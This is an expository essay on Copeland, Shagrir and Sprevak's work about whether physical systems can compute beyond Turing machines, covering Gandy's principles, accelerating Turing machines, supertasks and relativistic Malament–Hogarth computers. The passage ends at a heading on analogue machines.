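# Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir on the limits of physical computation: the theses of Gandy, Zuse and Penrose

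## From Turing's human computer to Gandy's machines, 1936 to 1985

Jack Copeland, Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak, philosophers of computation at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the University of Edinburgh, ask whether a physical system could compute, or simply do, something that no Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the abstract computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. In *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) count as physical any system that would operate in accord with the actual laws of nature, including idealized systems and systems that nobody will ever build. Their question is therefore about what physics permits and has little to do with engineering. Turing's 1936 paper addressed a different question, though it is often taken to answer this one.

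### The clerk and the machine

In 1936 a computer was a clerk who did calculations by rote for a business, government office or research establishment. Turing was working on a problem posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert, who had asked for a method to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. To show that no such method exists, Turing needed an exact account of what it means to follow a method, and he based it on how these clerks worked.

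Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined the clerk writing on paper ruled into squares like a child's arithmetic book, and then on a single strip of squares, since he thought the second dimension inessential. The clerk has a finite stock of symbols, because an infinite stock would include symbols too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in at most a fixed number B of squares at once; nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. When the clerk looks elsewhere, each new square lies within a fixed distance L of one already in view. A single operation changes at most one symbol. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine what the clerk does next, and only finitely many states of mind matter. For readers uneasy about states of mind, Turing offered an alternative in which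 the clerk does one step at a sitting and leaves a written note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note.

A simple machine can do all of this. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Each line of the table specifies what the machine does when it is in a given internal configuration and scans a given symbol. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and enter a specified configuration. The configurations correspond to the clerk's states of mind, and the machine uses several small moves to cover the squares the clerk could see at once. Turing's first example has four configurations and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. A function is Turing computable if some machine of this kind produces its value for every input.

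Turing also showed how to code any table of instructions as a whole number. The table for the machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately becomes a number of 47 digits. Since a number can be written on a tape, he could design a single machine that reads the coded table of any other machine and prints what that machine would print. This is the universal Turing machine, and in modern terms the coded table is its program.

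### The halting function and the oracles

Numbering the machines lets us define functions about them, such as the halting function h(m, n), which is 1 if machine number m eventually stops when it starts on input n, and 0 if it runs for ever. The problem of computing this function originated with the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, according to *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Copeland wrote in 1997 and revised in 2023, though writers usually credit it to Turing.

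No Turing machine computes h. Suppose a machine H did. Then one could build a machine D that takes a number n and uses H to find h(n, n). If the value is 1, D goes into an endless loop, and if it is 0, D stops. D has its own number, d, and can be run on input d. If D stops on d, then h(d, d) = 1, so D loops. If D runs forever on d, then h(d, d) = 0, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H does not exist.

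Turing's 1936 proof was closely related. He asked whether a machine could identify the machines that print digits forever. He showed that with such a tester one could build a machine that eventually reaches its own number and must then copy a digit it has not yet produced, which is impossible.

To compute the halting function, a universal machine can simulate machine m on input n and print 1 if the simulation stops. It cannot, in general, print 0 when the simulation goes on for ever, because it cannot rule out a later stop at any finite stage. Many of the imaginary machines in the later debate are designed to produce that 0.

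In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing considered oracle machines. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an extra basic operation, the oracle, that supplies values of some function no Turing machine can compute. Copeland and colleagues report that Turing would say only that the oracle works by "some unspecified means". First-order oracle machines have an oracle for h, so they compute h trivially. But the argument about D also works if "first-order oracle machine" replaces "Turing machine" throughout, so no first-order machine computes the halting function for first-order machines. Second-order machines have an oracle for that function, and the orders continue without end. There is therefore no most powerful oracle machine, although a universal Turing machine can do the work of every other Turing machine.

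### Does the Church-Turing thesis cover machines?

The American logician Alonzo Church reached the same negative answer to Hilbert's problem slightly before Turing, using a different formal definition of what a person can calculate. Turing soon proved that the two definitions cover the same functions of positive integers. Both men were trying to formalize the idea of an effective method, which consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity from a person who carries it out with pencil and paper. The Church-Turing thesis is that every function whose values a person can obtain by an effective method is Turing computable.

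Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, insist that the thesis is about what a person can compute. Turing's argument rests on limits to what the clerk can see and remember, so it doesn't show anything about a device that lacks those limits. If physicists found an object that reliably gave correct values of h, the thesis would survive, because no clerk could get those values by rote. On this reading the thesis has no bearing on what physics allows, and a limit on physical systems needs a separate argument.

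In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2011), Vincent Müller argues that Copeland and others restrict the thesis to humans because they believe hypercomputers are possible and don't want the thesis to be false. Hypercomputers are systems that compute what the universal Turing machine cannot. Müller grants that "computer" meant a person in the 1930s, but he notes that mechanical calculators had existed for centuries and that Turing, of all people, knew what a programmable machine might be. He quotes the opening paragraph of Turing's 1936 paper, where a number is computable "if its decimal can be written down by a machine", and a 1947 lecture in which Turing called "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" synonymous. He also finds it odd that Hilbert's problem should be unsolvable for humans yet perhaps solvable for machines.

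The texts mostly count against his view. The sentence from the opening paragraph begins "According to my definition", so it is a definition rather than a claim about machinery in general. Turing then justifies his definitions by the fact that human memory "is necessarily limited", a strange basis for a thesis about all machines. In the 1947 lecture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he explained that by a machine process he meant one that could be carried out by "the type of machine I was considering", that is, a Turing machine. On that reading, the remark about synonyms is just the Church-Turing thesis and its converse. Hilbert's problem was to find a method that people could follow, and proving that there is none does not settle what an exotic device might do.

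Some passages give Müller more support. In a 1937 review, Church described Turing's proposal in terms of a computing machine that occupies a finite space and has working parts of finite size. This seems to describe a physical machine, but in the same review Church called a human calculator with explicit instructions a kind of Turing machine. Turing remarked in his doctoral thesis that an oracle could not be a machine, but immediately went on to call a Turing machine equipped with an oracle a new kind of machine. It is not known whether he would have accepted a limit on all physical machines.

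Müller's point about motive is even weaker. In *Effective Computation by Human and Machine* (2002), Shagrir calls the human reading the dominant view, though he is a party to the dispute. Robin Gandy, a logician and Turing's only doctoral student, provides stronger evidence. He wrote in 1988 that Turing's limits do not obviously apply to mechanical devices, and that "Turing does not claim this". Gandy had already published an argument that a large class of machines cannot exceed Turing computability, so he had no reason to narrow the thesis to make room for hypercomputers.

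The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Müller defends a thesis about algorithms, whether a person or a machine carries them out. He agrees that not every function a machine can generate is Turing computable, and he calls the wider claim that they all are a straw man. He mainly objects to digital machines that are supposed to finish infinitely many steps, and this objection does not depend on what Turing meant in 1936.

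### Gandy's argument of 1980

Gandy set out to supply the separate argument about machines. He called its conclusion Thesis M, which states that whatever a machine can calculate is Turing computable. By "machine" he meant only discrete deterministic mechanical assemblies, which have separate states and no randomness. Copeland and Shagrir (2007), in *Physical Computation*, lay out his reasoning in two steps. The first describes these machines by four principles, and the second is a theorem about anything that satisfies them.

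The need for new principles came from parallel machines. Turing's clerk alters one symbol at a time, but one can conceive of a machine that prints any number of symbols at once. A good example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together under fixed local rules. (The engineer Konrad Zuse had proposed in a book of 1969 that the universe is one.) Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbors. At every tick of the clock four rules apply:

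- A cell that is on goes off if fewer than two of its neighbors are on.
- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbors are on.
- A cell that is on goes off if more than three of its neighbors are on.
- A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbors are on, and otherwise stays off.

Three cells in a horizontal row, for instance, turn into a vertical column of three. The middle cell has two neighbors that are on, so it stays on. The two end cells have one each and go off, while the cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come on. At the next tick the row returns. The grid has no maximum size, so there is no limit to how many cells can change at once.

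Gandy's Principle I describes a machine by a collection S of possible states and a rule F that turns each state into its successor. A machine starting in state S₀ passes through F(S₀), F(F(S₀)) and so on. In Life, a state is a complete pattern of on and off cells, and F applies the four rules to every cell at once.

Principle II sets a fixed limit on how many levels deep a state can nest parts within parts, though a machine may have any number of parts. Gandy represented states as hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets built up from basic items, sets of those items, sets of those sets, and so on. The Game of Life easily satisfies the principle because any pattern can be described by a list of pairs of cells, which gets longer as the grid grows but remains a list of lists.

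Principle III limits the number of types of basic part and requires that each state can be uniquely assembled from such parts. For Life, the parts can be pairs of adjacent cells with their symbols, such as (on, off) or (on, on). A few such types are enough for a grid of any size.

Gandy considered Principle IV, local causation, the most important of his principles. Under it, each part changes in a way that depends only on a bounded neighborhood of that part. In the Game of Life, a cell's neighborhood consists of the cell itself and the eight cells around it.

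Principle IV rests on two physical assumptions, that the machine's parts have a minimum size and that no change spreads faster than light. If one step lasts a time t, nothing farther away than ct, where c is the speed of light, can affect a part during that step. If every part is at least s across, the number of parts within that distance is at most a constant times (ct/s)³, so the neighborhood contains a bounded number of parts. There would be no such bound if changes could spread at any speed or if parts could be arbitrarily small.

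Gandy then proved his theorem that whatever a device satisfying Principles I to IV can calculate is Turing computable. The Game of Life illustrates the idea. A neighborhood of nine cells has 2⁹ = 512 possible configurations, so a table of 512 lines fixes the next state of any cell. Given a finite starting pattern, a Turing machine can go through the cells one by one, consult the table, and write the new pattern on a fresh stretch of tape, although the grid itself updates all its cells at once. The general proof is much harder, because a Gandy machine (any machine that satisfies the four principles) may have arbitrarily many processors working on overlapping regions, even printing on the same part of a tape. The textbook method for merging a fixed number of parallel Turing machines into one does not cover that case. Sieg and Byrnes (1999), in *An Abstract Model for Parallel Computations*,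 later gave a simplified treatment. They stress that Turing traced his restrictions to the limits of human memory, while Gandy appealed to physical considerations.

The theorem applies only to devices that satisfy the principles. To extend it to all discrete deterministic mechanical assemblies, Gandy needed a further premise, Thesis P, the claim that all such assemblies satisfy them. Thesis P is not a mathematical claim and cannot be proved from the principles. Gandy himself excluded "essentially analogue" devices, whose quantities vary continuously. He also conceded that Principle IV fails in a Newtonian world, where rigid rods could be of any length and messengers could travel at any speed, and he left finding a replacement as an open problem. Copeland and Shagrir accept the theorem but reject Thesis P because, they argue, it contains a hidden and overly narrow idea of determinism.

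### Three strengths of physical thesis

In 1985, five years after Gandy's paper, two physicists made claims that covered far more than machines. Stephen Wolfram proposed that universal computers "can simulate any physical system", and described this as a physical form of the Church-Turing hypothesis. David Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computation, put forward a similar principle for every system that can be realized by finite means. He saw that the principle fails if the simulator is a universal Turing machine and the simulation has to be perfect, because classical systems vary continuously and Turing machines do not. He therefore proposed a universal quantum computer, which he said, without proof, could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Copeland and Shagrir keep the Turing machine but require only that it simulate a system to any chosen degree of accuracy.

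By then several different claims had similar names. The labels that now separate them date from 2011, when the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguished "modest" from "bold" theses, and 2018, when Copeland and colleagues added "super-bold".

| Thesis | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computer computes is Turing computable. |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every physical system to any chosen accuracy. |
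| Super-bold | A Turing machine can answer every question about a physical system's behavior, to any chosen accuracy. |

The super-bold thesis entails the bold one, which entails the modest one. Gandy's thesis is modest because it concerns what machines calculate, although his theorem also shows something bolder about the class of systems it covers. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to behavior that is not Turing computable. Whether nature allows those starting conditions is an open question. If it does, the bold thesis is false, but the modest thesis is unaffected as long as a spreading wave does not count as a computer.

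The difference between the bold and super-bold theses is easiest to see in the universal Turing machine. For any program on its tape and any number of steps, say a million, a second Turing machine can work out exactly what the tape will look like after that many steps by running the same program for that long. This is all the bold thesis requires. Whether the machine will ever stop is a question about its whole run rather than any particular step, and the argument about D shows that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. If a machine with an endless tape counts as an idealized physical system, the super-bold thesis is therefore false.

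The same thing happens in Life, where some very large patterns behave as universal Turing machines. One can calculate the next state of such a pattern from the four rules, but no algorithm can decide, for every program it might run, whether the embedded machine will halt. Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics, pointed out that some questions in physics have the same open-ended form, such as whether the solar system is stable and whether a given system's motion is periodic.

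## Do accelerating machines compute the uncomputable? The debate from 1998 to 2016

A universal Turing machine cannot in general report that a machine it simulates will never stop, because it would first have to finish an endless run. In the 1990s Copeland began to ask what would follow if a Turing machine could complete such a run in a finite time by working faster and faster.

### An endless run in two moments

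Bertrand Russell had already described this schedule in a lecture in Boston in 1914, while discussing Zeno's paradox of the racecourse. A runner who needs 30 seconds for the first half of the course, 15 for the next quarter, and so on, finishes in one minute. The philosopher Ralph Blake and the mathematician Hermann Weyl independently proposed the same schedule in 1926 and 1927. Weyl imagined a machine that used it to check every natural number. In 1935 the philosopher Alice Ambrose wrote that it is logically impossible to run through the whole decimal expansion of π. Russell replied that he would have called it "medically impossible", since a man's skill might increase so fast that each operation took him half as long as the one before.

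Copeland began to think seriously about such machines after the audience at a talk he gave in London in October 1995 questioned him hard. In *Even Turing Machines Can Compute Uncomputable Functions* (1998), Copeland applied the schedule to Turing's own machines. Turing had listed the operations that his machines perform but had not said how long they take. An accelerating Turing machine, which performs each step in half the time of the step before, therefore has the same tape and the same kind of instruction table as any other Turing machine. If the first step takes one moment, n steps take

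1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

moments. Ten steps take about 1.998 moments and twenty take about 1.999998. Every step ends before moment 2, however late it comes in the sequence, and by moment 2 the endless run is over. The philosopher James Thomson coined the word "supertask" in 1954 for a task that consists of infinitely many smaller ones.

Copeland (2002), in *Accelerating Turing Machines*, gives a program for the halting function h. The user writes the number m of some Turing machine on the tape, followed by an input n. The accelerating machine prints 0 on a designated square to the left of these numbers and then simulates machine m on input n. If the simulation stops, the scanner returns to the designated square, changes the 0 to 1 and halts. If the simulation never stops, the 0 remains. The user reads the square at moment 2. If the simulation stops, the accelerating machine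 prints the 1 before moment 2, however many steps this takes, so a 0 at that time means that machine m never stops on input n.

A similar program would solve Hilbert's problem. The machine derives the theorems of first-order logic one after another and compares each with the user's formula. It changes the 0 to 1 if it finds a match.

### Reading the answer from outside

This appears to contradict the halting theorem, because the accelerating machine has no part that an ordinary Turing machine lacks. Copeland answers that "compute" has two senses. A machine computes a function in the internal sense if it produces each value and then halts, and the machine alone shows that it has halted, for example by stopping moving, sounding a hooter or writing an agreed string of digits. A machine computes a function in the external sense if each value appears in a designated place at a preset time after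 the input, whatever the machine does next. In a logic circuit, for example, the value can appear at the output after a fixed delay, and the signal there at other times may be meaningless.

The halting theorem is about computing in the internal sense. Its proof supposes a halting tester H and builds a machine D that stops when H gives the answer 0, so H must reach a step at which it has finished with the answer 0. The accelerating machine never reaches such a step when the simulation is endless. Its square shows 0 from the beginning, but the machine's state at any given step doesn't determine whether the 0 is final. Only a user with a clock can tell that it is. Copeland concludes that the accelerating machine computes h externally but not internally, which is consistent with the theorem.

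One could attach a clock and a bell that rings at moment 2. The combined device would compute h internally, but it would no longer be a Turing machine. Copeland describes a device of this sort as an oracle machine. An ordinary universal machine passes a question to an accelerating one, waits two moments and records the result. It uses a fresh accelerating machine for each question, which avoids having to explain how to reset a used one. This device is at the bottom of the hierarchy of oracle machines.

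The physicist Karl Svozil argued in 1998 that accelerating machines could compute their own halting function, in which case the same kind of argument that rules out H would apply to them. Ord and Kieu (2005), in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, reply that an accelerating machine always gives a value by the outside clock, so in that sense its own halting problem is trivial. A contradiction would require a machine that acts on the final answer, but the machine has no steps left by the time the answer is final. If the machines are extended to use one another's results, they can still solve the halting problem for Turing machines but not their own.

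### Thomson's lamp and the state at moment 2

Computing in the external sense requires something to read at moment 2, and Thomson had thought supertasks break down at exactly this point. His example was a reading lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is off at first. Someone presses the button after one minute, again after another half minute, and so on, completing infinitely many presses in two minutes. Thomson argued that the lamp must then be either on or off, but can be neither. It cannot be on, because nobody turned it on without at once turning it off. It cannot be off, because after the first press nobody turned it off without at once turning it on.

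Paul Benacerraf found the mistake in 1962. Thomson's instructions cover only times before the end of the second minute, so the lamp could be either on or off from then on without conflicting with what happened earlier. Thomson conceded in 1970 that his argument was "worthless", but he still thought that anyone who believes in such machines should be able to say what state they end up in. Copeland agrees that this is a good question.

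Thomson had also tried to show that no machine could write out all the digits of π. He imagined connecting such a machine to a second one whose dial shows whether the latest digit is odd or even, and asked what the dial would show at the end. Copeland replies that two devices can each be possible even if their combination is not. For example, one device can keep the voltage across a wire high and another can keep it low, but they cannot both do so on the same wire at once.

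Copeland has an answer to Thomson's question for the π machine. In his version, the scanner writes each digit on a new square and moves steadily to the right, while an attached generator supplies more tape. If the first square takes a second and is a meter wide, the scanner travels at 1 meter per second, then 2, then 4, with no upper limit. Newton's equations allow a body that speeds up in this way to disappear from the universe, and Copeland says that at two seconds the scanner is "nowhere". The user is left holding the end of an infinitely long tape with every digit of π on it.

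This settles the case of a scanner that moves steadily away. It's less clear what to say about one that keeps returning to the coded table of the machine it is simulating, since its position, like the state of the lamp, may alternate without settling. But the user doesn't need the scanner to read the answer. It matters only whether the mark on the designated square at moment 2 depends on the run.

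The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton suggested in 1996 that Thomson's argument seems convincing because people assume persistence, meaning that a thing stays as it is until something changes it. Müller argues that a hypercomputer needs this assumption and that the assumption leads to a contradiction. He considers an accelerating machine that writes each digit of π into a single variable N, which changes only when the program changes it. At moment 2, N must contain some digit D. The program cannot have written another digit after D, or N would contain that digit instead. D must therefore be the last digit of π, but π has no last digit. Giving up the assumption about N removes the contradiction, but then nothing connects the contents of N with the computation, and the machine has no output.

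Müller grants that the halting program is different, because it changes its square at most once and neither answer is contradictory in itself. He looks for a principle that would permit this program and exclude the one for π. One candidate is that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes. But he argues that a final 0 counts as output only if it is an effect of all infinitely many steps, so the principle would exclude the halting program too. He rejects two similar candidates for similar reasons and concludes that the burden is on the defenders of hypercomputing.

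A weaker form of persistence seems to meet his demand. On this assumption, a square keeps its mark at moment 2 if nothing altered it after some earlier time. The designated square either shows 0 throughout or changes to 1 at some step and stays that way, so it has a definite mark at moment 2. The mark also depends on the whole run, because a stop at any step of the simulation would have changed it. The weaker assumption implies nothing about the lamp or the variable N, because they never stop changing. But Müller is right that the defender has to add an assumption, since Turing's definition doesn't cover what happens to marks after infinitely many steps.

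### Is it still a Turing machine?

Shagrir had already objected on these grounds in *Super-Tasks, Accelerating Turing Machines and Uncomputability* (2004), which argues that accelerating Turing machines do not solve the halting problem. In a Turing machine, each configuration, which includes the contents of the tape, determines the next. Moment 2 has no step immediately before it, so the definition gives the machine no configuration at that time. The square could show 0, 1 or 17 without contradicting the program.

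Shagrir thinks people overlook this because they switch between two views of the device. They begin with a Turing machine, fully described by its table and tape, and end with a physical object whose tape persists. If anything computes h, it is the physical object. The accelerating Turing machine computes only what its slower counterpart does. It returns 1 if the simulated machine halts and otherwise never returns a value. Ord had made much the same point in *Hypercomputation* (2002). A Turing machine's output is by definition what is on the tape after it halts, so extra speed makes no difference unless one redefines the output as whatever is on a certain square after two units of time.

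The mathematicians Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis also extended the definition of the machine itself, with their infinite time Turing machines. *Post's problem for supertasks has both positive and negative solutions* describes how these work. After infinitely many steps, the scanner returns to its starting position and the machine enters a special limit state. Each square then takes the "lim sup" of its earlier values, which is 1 if the square showed 1 at arbitrarily late steps and 0 otherwise. A square that alternated like Thomson's lamp would show 1 by stipulation. The machine then goes on computing. Shagrir accepts that it computes h, but attributes its extra power to the new rule for the limit stage, not to its speed.

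Copeland and Shagrir resolved much of their disagreement in a joint paper, *Do accelerating Turing machines compute the uncomputable?* (2011). They point out that writers had been using "accelerating Turing machine" for two different kinds of machine. The specification of an end-stage-in machine includes the stage at moment 2, as that of an infinite time Turing machine does. Such a machine performs what Benacerraf called a super-duper task, infinitely many steps followed by one more. The specification of an end-stage-out machine covers only the steps before moment 2. Copeland and Shagrir argue that end-stage-in machines are not Turing machines, so their ability to compute h is no paradox. End-stage-out machines are Turing machines, but they do not compute h in the internal sense.

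Whether accelerating Turing machines can compute h in the external sense depends on what a Turing machine is. Purists hold that it is a purely abstract object, like a number, so there is no moment at which anyone could look at its tape. Realists hold that it is an idealized machine that exists in space and time and whose parts act on one another. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that an accelerating Turing machine can compute h externally if realism is correct but not if purism is. They also argue that Turing was not a purist.

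The user must be able to read the answer at a definite time. Copeland and Shagrir note that if the user could wait for the whole of time, even an ordinary Turing machine would compute h externally, since its 0 changes at some time if the simulated machine halts and never changes if it doesn't. The external sense would then be too easy to satisfy to be interesting.

In their joint paper, Copeland and Shagrir accept both Copeland's external computation and Shagrir's point that the specification does not extend to moment 2. Realism allows the tape to exist at moment 2, but it still seems to need an assumption about persistence to connect the mark on the tape with the run. Shagrir also kept his diagnosis. *Supertasks do not increase computational power* (2012) grants that some supertask machines compute more than Turing machines do, and attributes this to the "right kind" of computational structure.

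Dresner and Rechter (2016), in *From Symbol to ‘Symbol’, to Abstract Symbol*, defend purism. They concede that Turing presented his machines in a partly realist way but argue that his treatment of symbols made the purist conception possible. Once Turing had limited the clerk to a finite stock of symbols, the table of instructions depended only on which symbol was present, not on its shape. Dresner and Rechter add that purism is important for analyzing what Turing machines can compute and for debates about how physical systems realize them. This is a good reason to keep the abstract conception, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion of the 2011 paper, which is conditional on realism.

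### What acceleration adds

In *A Note on Accelerated Turing Machines* (2010), the computer scientists Cristian Calude and Ludwig Staiger prove that accelerating machines that use only a finite amount of tape on each input can compute only what ordinary Turing machines can, even if the user can read the result at the end. A machine has only finitely many configurations on a finite stretch of tape. With 5 internal states and 2 symbols, for example, it can have at most 5 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 51,200 configurations on 10 squares. If it runs for more than 51,200 steps, it must repeat a configuration, and since each configuration determines the next, it will then repeat the same loop forever.

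An ordinary Turing machine can therefore simulate the run and list its configurations. If the run stops, the simulator outputs "halts", and if a configuration repeats, it outputs "never halts". One of these must happen, and no limit on the tape needs to be set in advance. So an accelerating machine that computes something uncomputable must use an infinite amount of tape on at least one input. Using a finite amount on each input isn't enough, even if that amount grows without limit as the inputs get longer.

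The power of an accelerating machine with an infinite tape depends on what counts as its answer. Calude and Staiger consider answers based on which internal states occur during the run. Machines can then accept exactly the sets of inputs that can be built, using finitely many unions, intersections and complements, from sets whose members a Turing machine can list. If the answer depends instead on which states recur infinitely often, machines can accept more sets, although they run at the same speed. This fits Shagrir's view that the extra power comes from something other than the supertask.

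In *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, Warren and Waxman (2019) ask whether accelerating machines could help to explain mathematical truth. Benacerraf and Hilary Putnam had suggested that if we can make sense of completing infinitely many operations, we can make sense of truth in number theory. Warren and Waxman consider a machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the machine finds no counterexample, it has confirmed the conjecture for 4, 6, 8 and so on. But the standard axioms of arithmetic already prove each of these instances if it is true. Inferring the general statement from all its instances requires a further principle, such as the omega rule. The omega rule and the axioms together settle every question of arithmetic without any machine. Warren and Waxman accept that we could use the machine to find out whether the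 conjecture is true, but deny that it would explain why there is a fact of the matter.

No real machine could keep to the halving schedule. If the scanner crosses the first one-meter square in a second, it has to exceed the speed of light on the thirtieth. Copeland's vanishing scanner belongs to Newtonian physics for the same reason. Smaller parts would avoid such speeds, but *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that they would run into quantum limits, and that the machine would also need exponentially growing bandwidth. Relativity does not rule out every supertask, however. Shagrir notes that some spacetimes consistent with Einstein's equations would let a computer running at an ordinary pace complete infinitely many steps within a finite time for an observer elsewhere.

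## The case against Gandy's generality, from 2007

In their 2007 paper, Copeland and Shagrir challenge Gandy's Thesis P, the premise that every discrete deterministic mechanical assembly satisfies his four principles, but not his theorem. Gandy thought the principles held wherever parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. Copeland and Shagrir argue that the principles can fail even under those conditions. Central to their case are spacetimes in which an ordinary computer can complete infinitely many steps during an observer's finite lifetime.

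### Uncomputable timing and shrinking machines

Their first discrete example is a pair of ordinary Turing machines that share a tape. One machine prints only 1s and the other only 0s, each on the next blank square. If both are due to print at once, the machine that prints 1s goes first. If the two run in step, or if the gaps between their steps follow a computable pattern, a universal Turing machine can compute everything that appears on the tape.

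But suppose the gaps follow no computable pattern. They could make the tape show a 1 for each Turing machine on a numbered list, followed by a 0 if that machine halts when started on a blank tape. If the first and third machines halt and the second does not, the shared tape begins 10110. No Turing machine can produce the whole sequence, because the sequence would show whether each machine on the list halts.

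Copeland and Shagrir imagine a universe where this timing is a brute fact, perhaps a result of where the user puts one of the machines. Nothing in the universe is random, and everything happens in separate steps. Gandy's framework can't accommodate this timing. A computable clock could be included in the description of the machine's initial state, but this clock would make the description uncomputable. The example shows that Gandy left something out. It is weaker evidence about the power of machines, since the uncomputable sequence is already present in the universe and the two machines only copy it onto a tape.

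The mathematician Brian Davies described a more mechanical device in 2001. He assumed a Newtonian universe where matter keeps its properties however finely one divides it, and wanted his design to be consistent with "any physics known in the year 1850". Each of his machines resembles the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. Each also has a robotic factory that builds a smaller, faster copy of the machine and the factory.

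To find out whether a program halts, the first machine simulates one step and builds a second machine, which simulates the next step and builds a third. The machines' sizes and working times shrink geometrically, so the infinite series takes up little more room than the first machine and finishes in, say, a minute. If any machine finds that the program has halted, it signals back to the first, which prints "halts". If the minute passes without a signal, the first machine prints "does not halt".

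This design needs arbitrarily small parts, which Gandy ruled out, but it doesn't need unlimited signal speeds, infinitely strong materials or infinite energy in a finite volume. Accelerating machines violate his other physical assumption, the limit on speed. He could have set aside both kinds of machine as outside his subject.

### The relativistic machine

Gandy could not have set aside the relativistic machine so easily. It consists of two standard digital computers, and its signals never travel faster than light. Pitowsky proposed a machine of this type in 1990, and the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth then found spacetimes in general relativity where it would work. In *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability*, Hogarth defines these Malament–Hogarth spacetimes as those containing an endless path that takes infinitely long by the clock of anyone who follows it, yet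 lies wholly in the past of a single point. One computer follows the endless path, while the other, the observer, reaches the point in a finite time, say an hour.

The machine deals with a halting question as follows:

1. The user gives the observer the number m of a program and an input n.
2. The observer prints 0 in its output cell and sends m and n to the other computer.
3. The other computer simulates program m on input n, one step at a time and at an ordinary speed.
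4. If the simulation stops, the other computer sends a signal, and the observer changes the 0 to 1.
5. When the hour is over, the user reads the cell.

Even if the program stops after a trillion years of the other computer's time, the signal arrives within the observer's hour, so a 0 at the end of the hour means that the program never stops.

Since the machine computes something that no Gandy machine can, it must violate one of the principles. Copeland and Shagrir argue that it violates Principle I, which requires a rule F that turns each state into the next. The machine meets this requirement if a signal comes, but if none comes, the other computer has no last step, so there is no state immediately before the observer's final 0 from which F could produce it. Adding a state called "the other computer has ceased to exist" doesn't help, because no state comes immediately before that one either.

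Gandy's definition of "deterministic" was looser than his principle. He required only that the "subsequent behaviour of the device is uniquely determined" by "a complete description of its initial state". Copeland and Shagrir argue that the relativistic machine meets this definition, because the program and its input determine whether a signal will ever come, and so whether the cell ends up showing 0 or 1. They describe the final 0 as a limit of all the earlier states in which the other computer sent no signal. The machine lacks the stronger property of being Gandy-deterministic, which requires every state after the first to have an immediate predecessor that determines it.

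The accelerating and shrinking machines also lack this property, but the relativistic machine is a better counterexample because it respects both of Gandy's physical assumptions. It also avoids the dispute over whether an accelerating Turing machine has any state at moment 2. The observer is an ordinary computer that is still running normally at the end of the hour, so its output cell is certainly in some state then.

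A defender of Gandy could reply that, by definition, every state of a discrete machine after the first has an immediate predecessor. This would protect Thesis P from the relativistic machine. But the thesis would then exclude machines that reach a result after infinitely many steps, which are the machines in dispute.

### Does it compute?

Wilfried Sieg, who helped to simplify Gandy's proof, claimed in 2002 that Gandy's account of machine computation is "as general and convincing" as Turing's account of human computation. Copeland and colleagues disagree, partly because Gandy distinguished "mechanical" from "physical" devices and claimed to cover only the mechanical ones. They add that Principle I does not directly apply to algorithms that use chance or run asynchronously. Many of these algorithms compute only what a Turing machine can, so Gandy's account also omits some ordinary computing.

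They also concede, in Sieg's favor, that the relativistic machine does not execute an algorithm in the classical sense, because a classical algorithm has no stage that comes after infinitely many steps. If computing means executing such an algorithm, the machine does not compute the halting function, and Gandy's thesis survives. Copeland and colleagues reply that the machine does compute on several current accounts of physical computation, including some based on what a system's states represent and others based on its causal organization. Choosing the classical meaning is reasonable, but much of the limit on machines would then come from the meaning of "algorithm" rather than from facts about parts and signals.

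Gandy had another reason for keeping his principles as they were. He remarked that if one weakens any of them significantly, in almost any way, "every function becomes calculable". David Israel later endorsed this as an argument that the principles are necessary. A Turing machine that Fred Abramson described in 1971, which can store a real number on a single square, shows how every function could become calculable. The infinitely many digits of one real number can list all the values of the halting function, or of any other function from whole numbers to 0 and 1, so the machine only has to look them up.

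Copeland and Shagrir see nothing absurd in this. In their view, a function is computable only relative to some set of capacities and resources, and "uncomputable" usually means uncomputable with the resources of a Turing machine. Every function is trivially computable relative to itself, but which functions are computable relative to the laws of the actual world is a substantial question.

The relativistic machine supports this reply, since it gives up Gandy-determinism without making everything computable. The possible programs for any one such arrangement are finite texts, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions of whole numbers to number in this way. The gain in power is still considerable, since Hogarth showed in 1994 that a machine in a suitable spacetime could settle any statement of arithmetic. In *The Extent of Computation in Malament–Hogarth Spacetimes*,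 Welch (2008) investigated how far such computations can go. Gandy's worry applies better to the two machines with the shared tape, because their timing could encode any function.

### Gandy's argument about analogue machines

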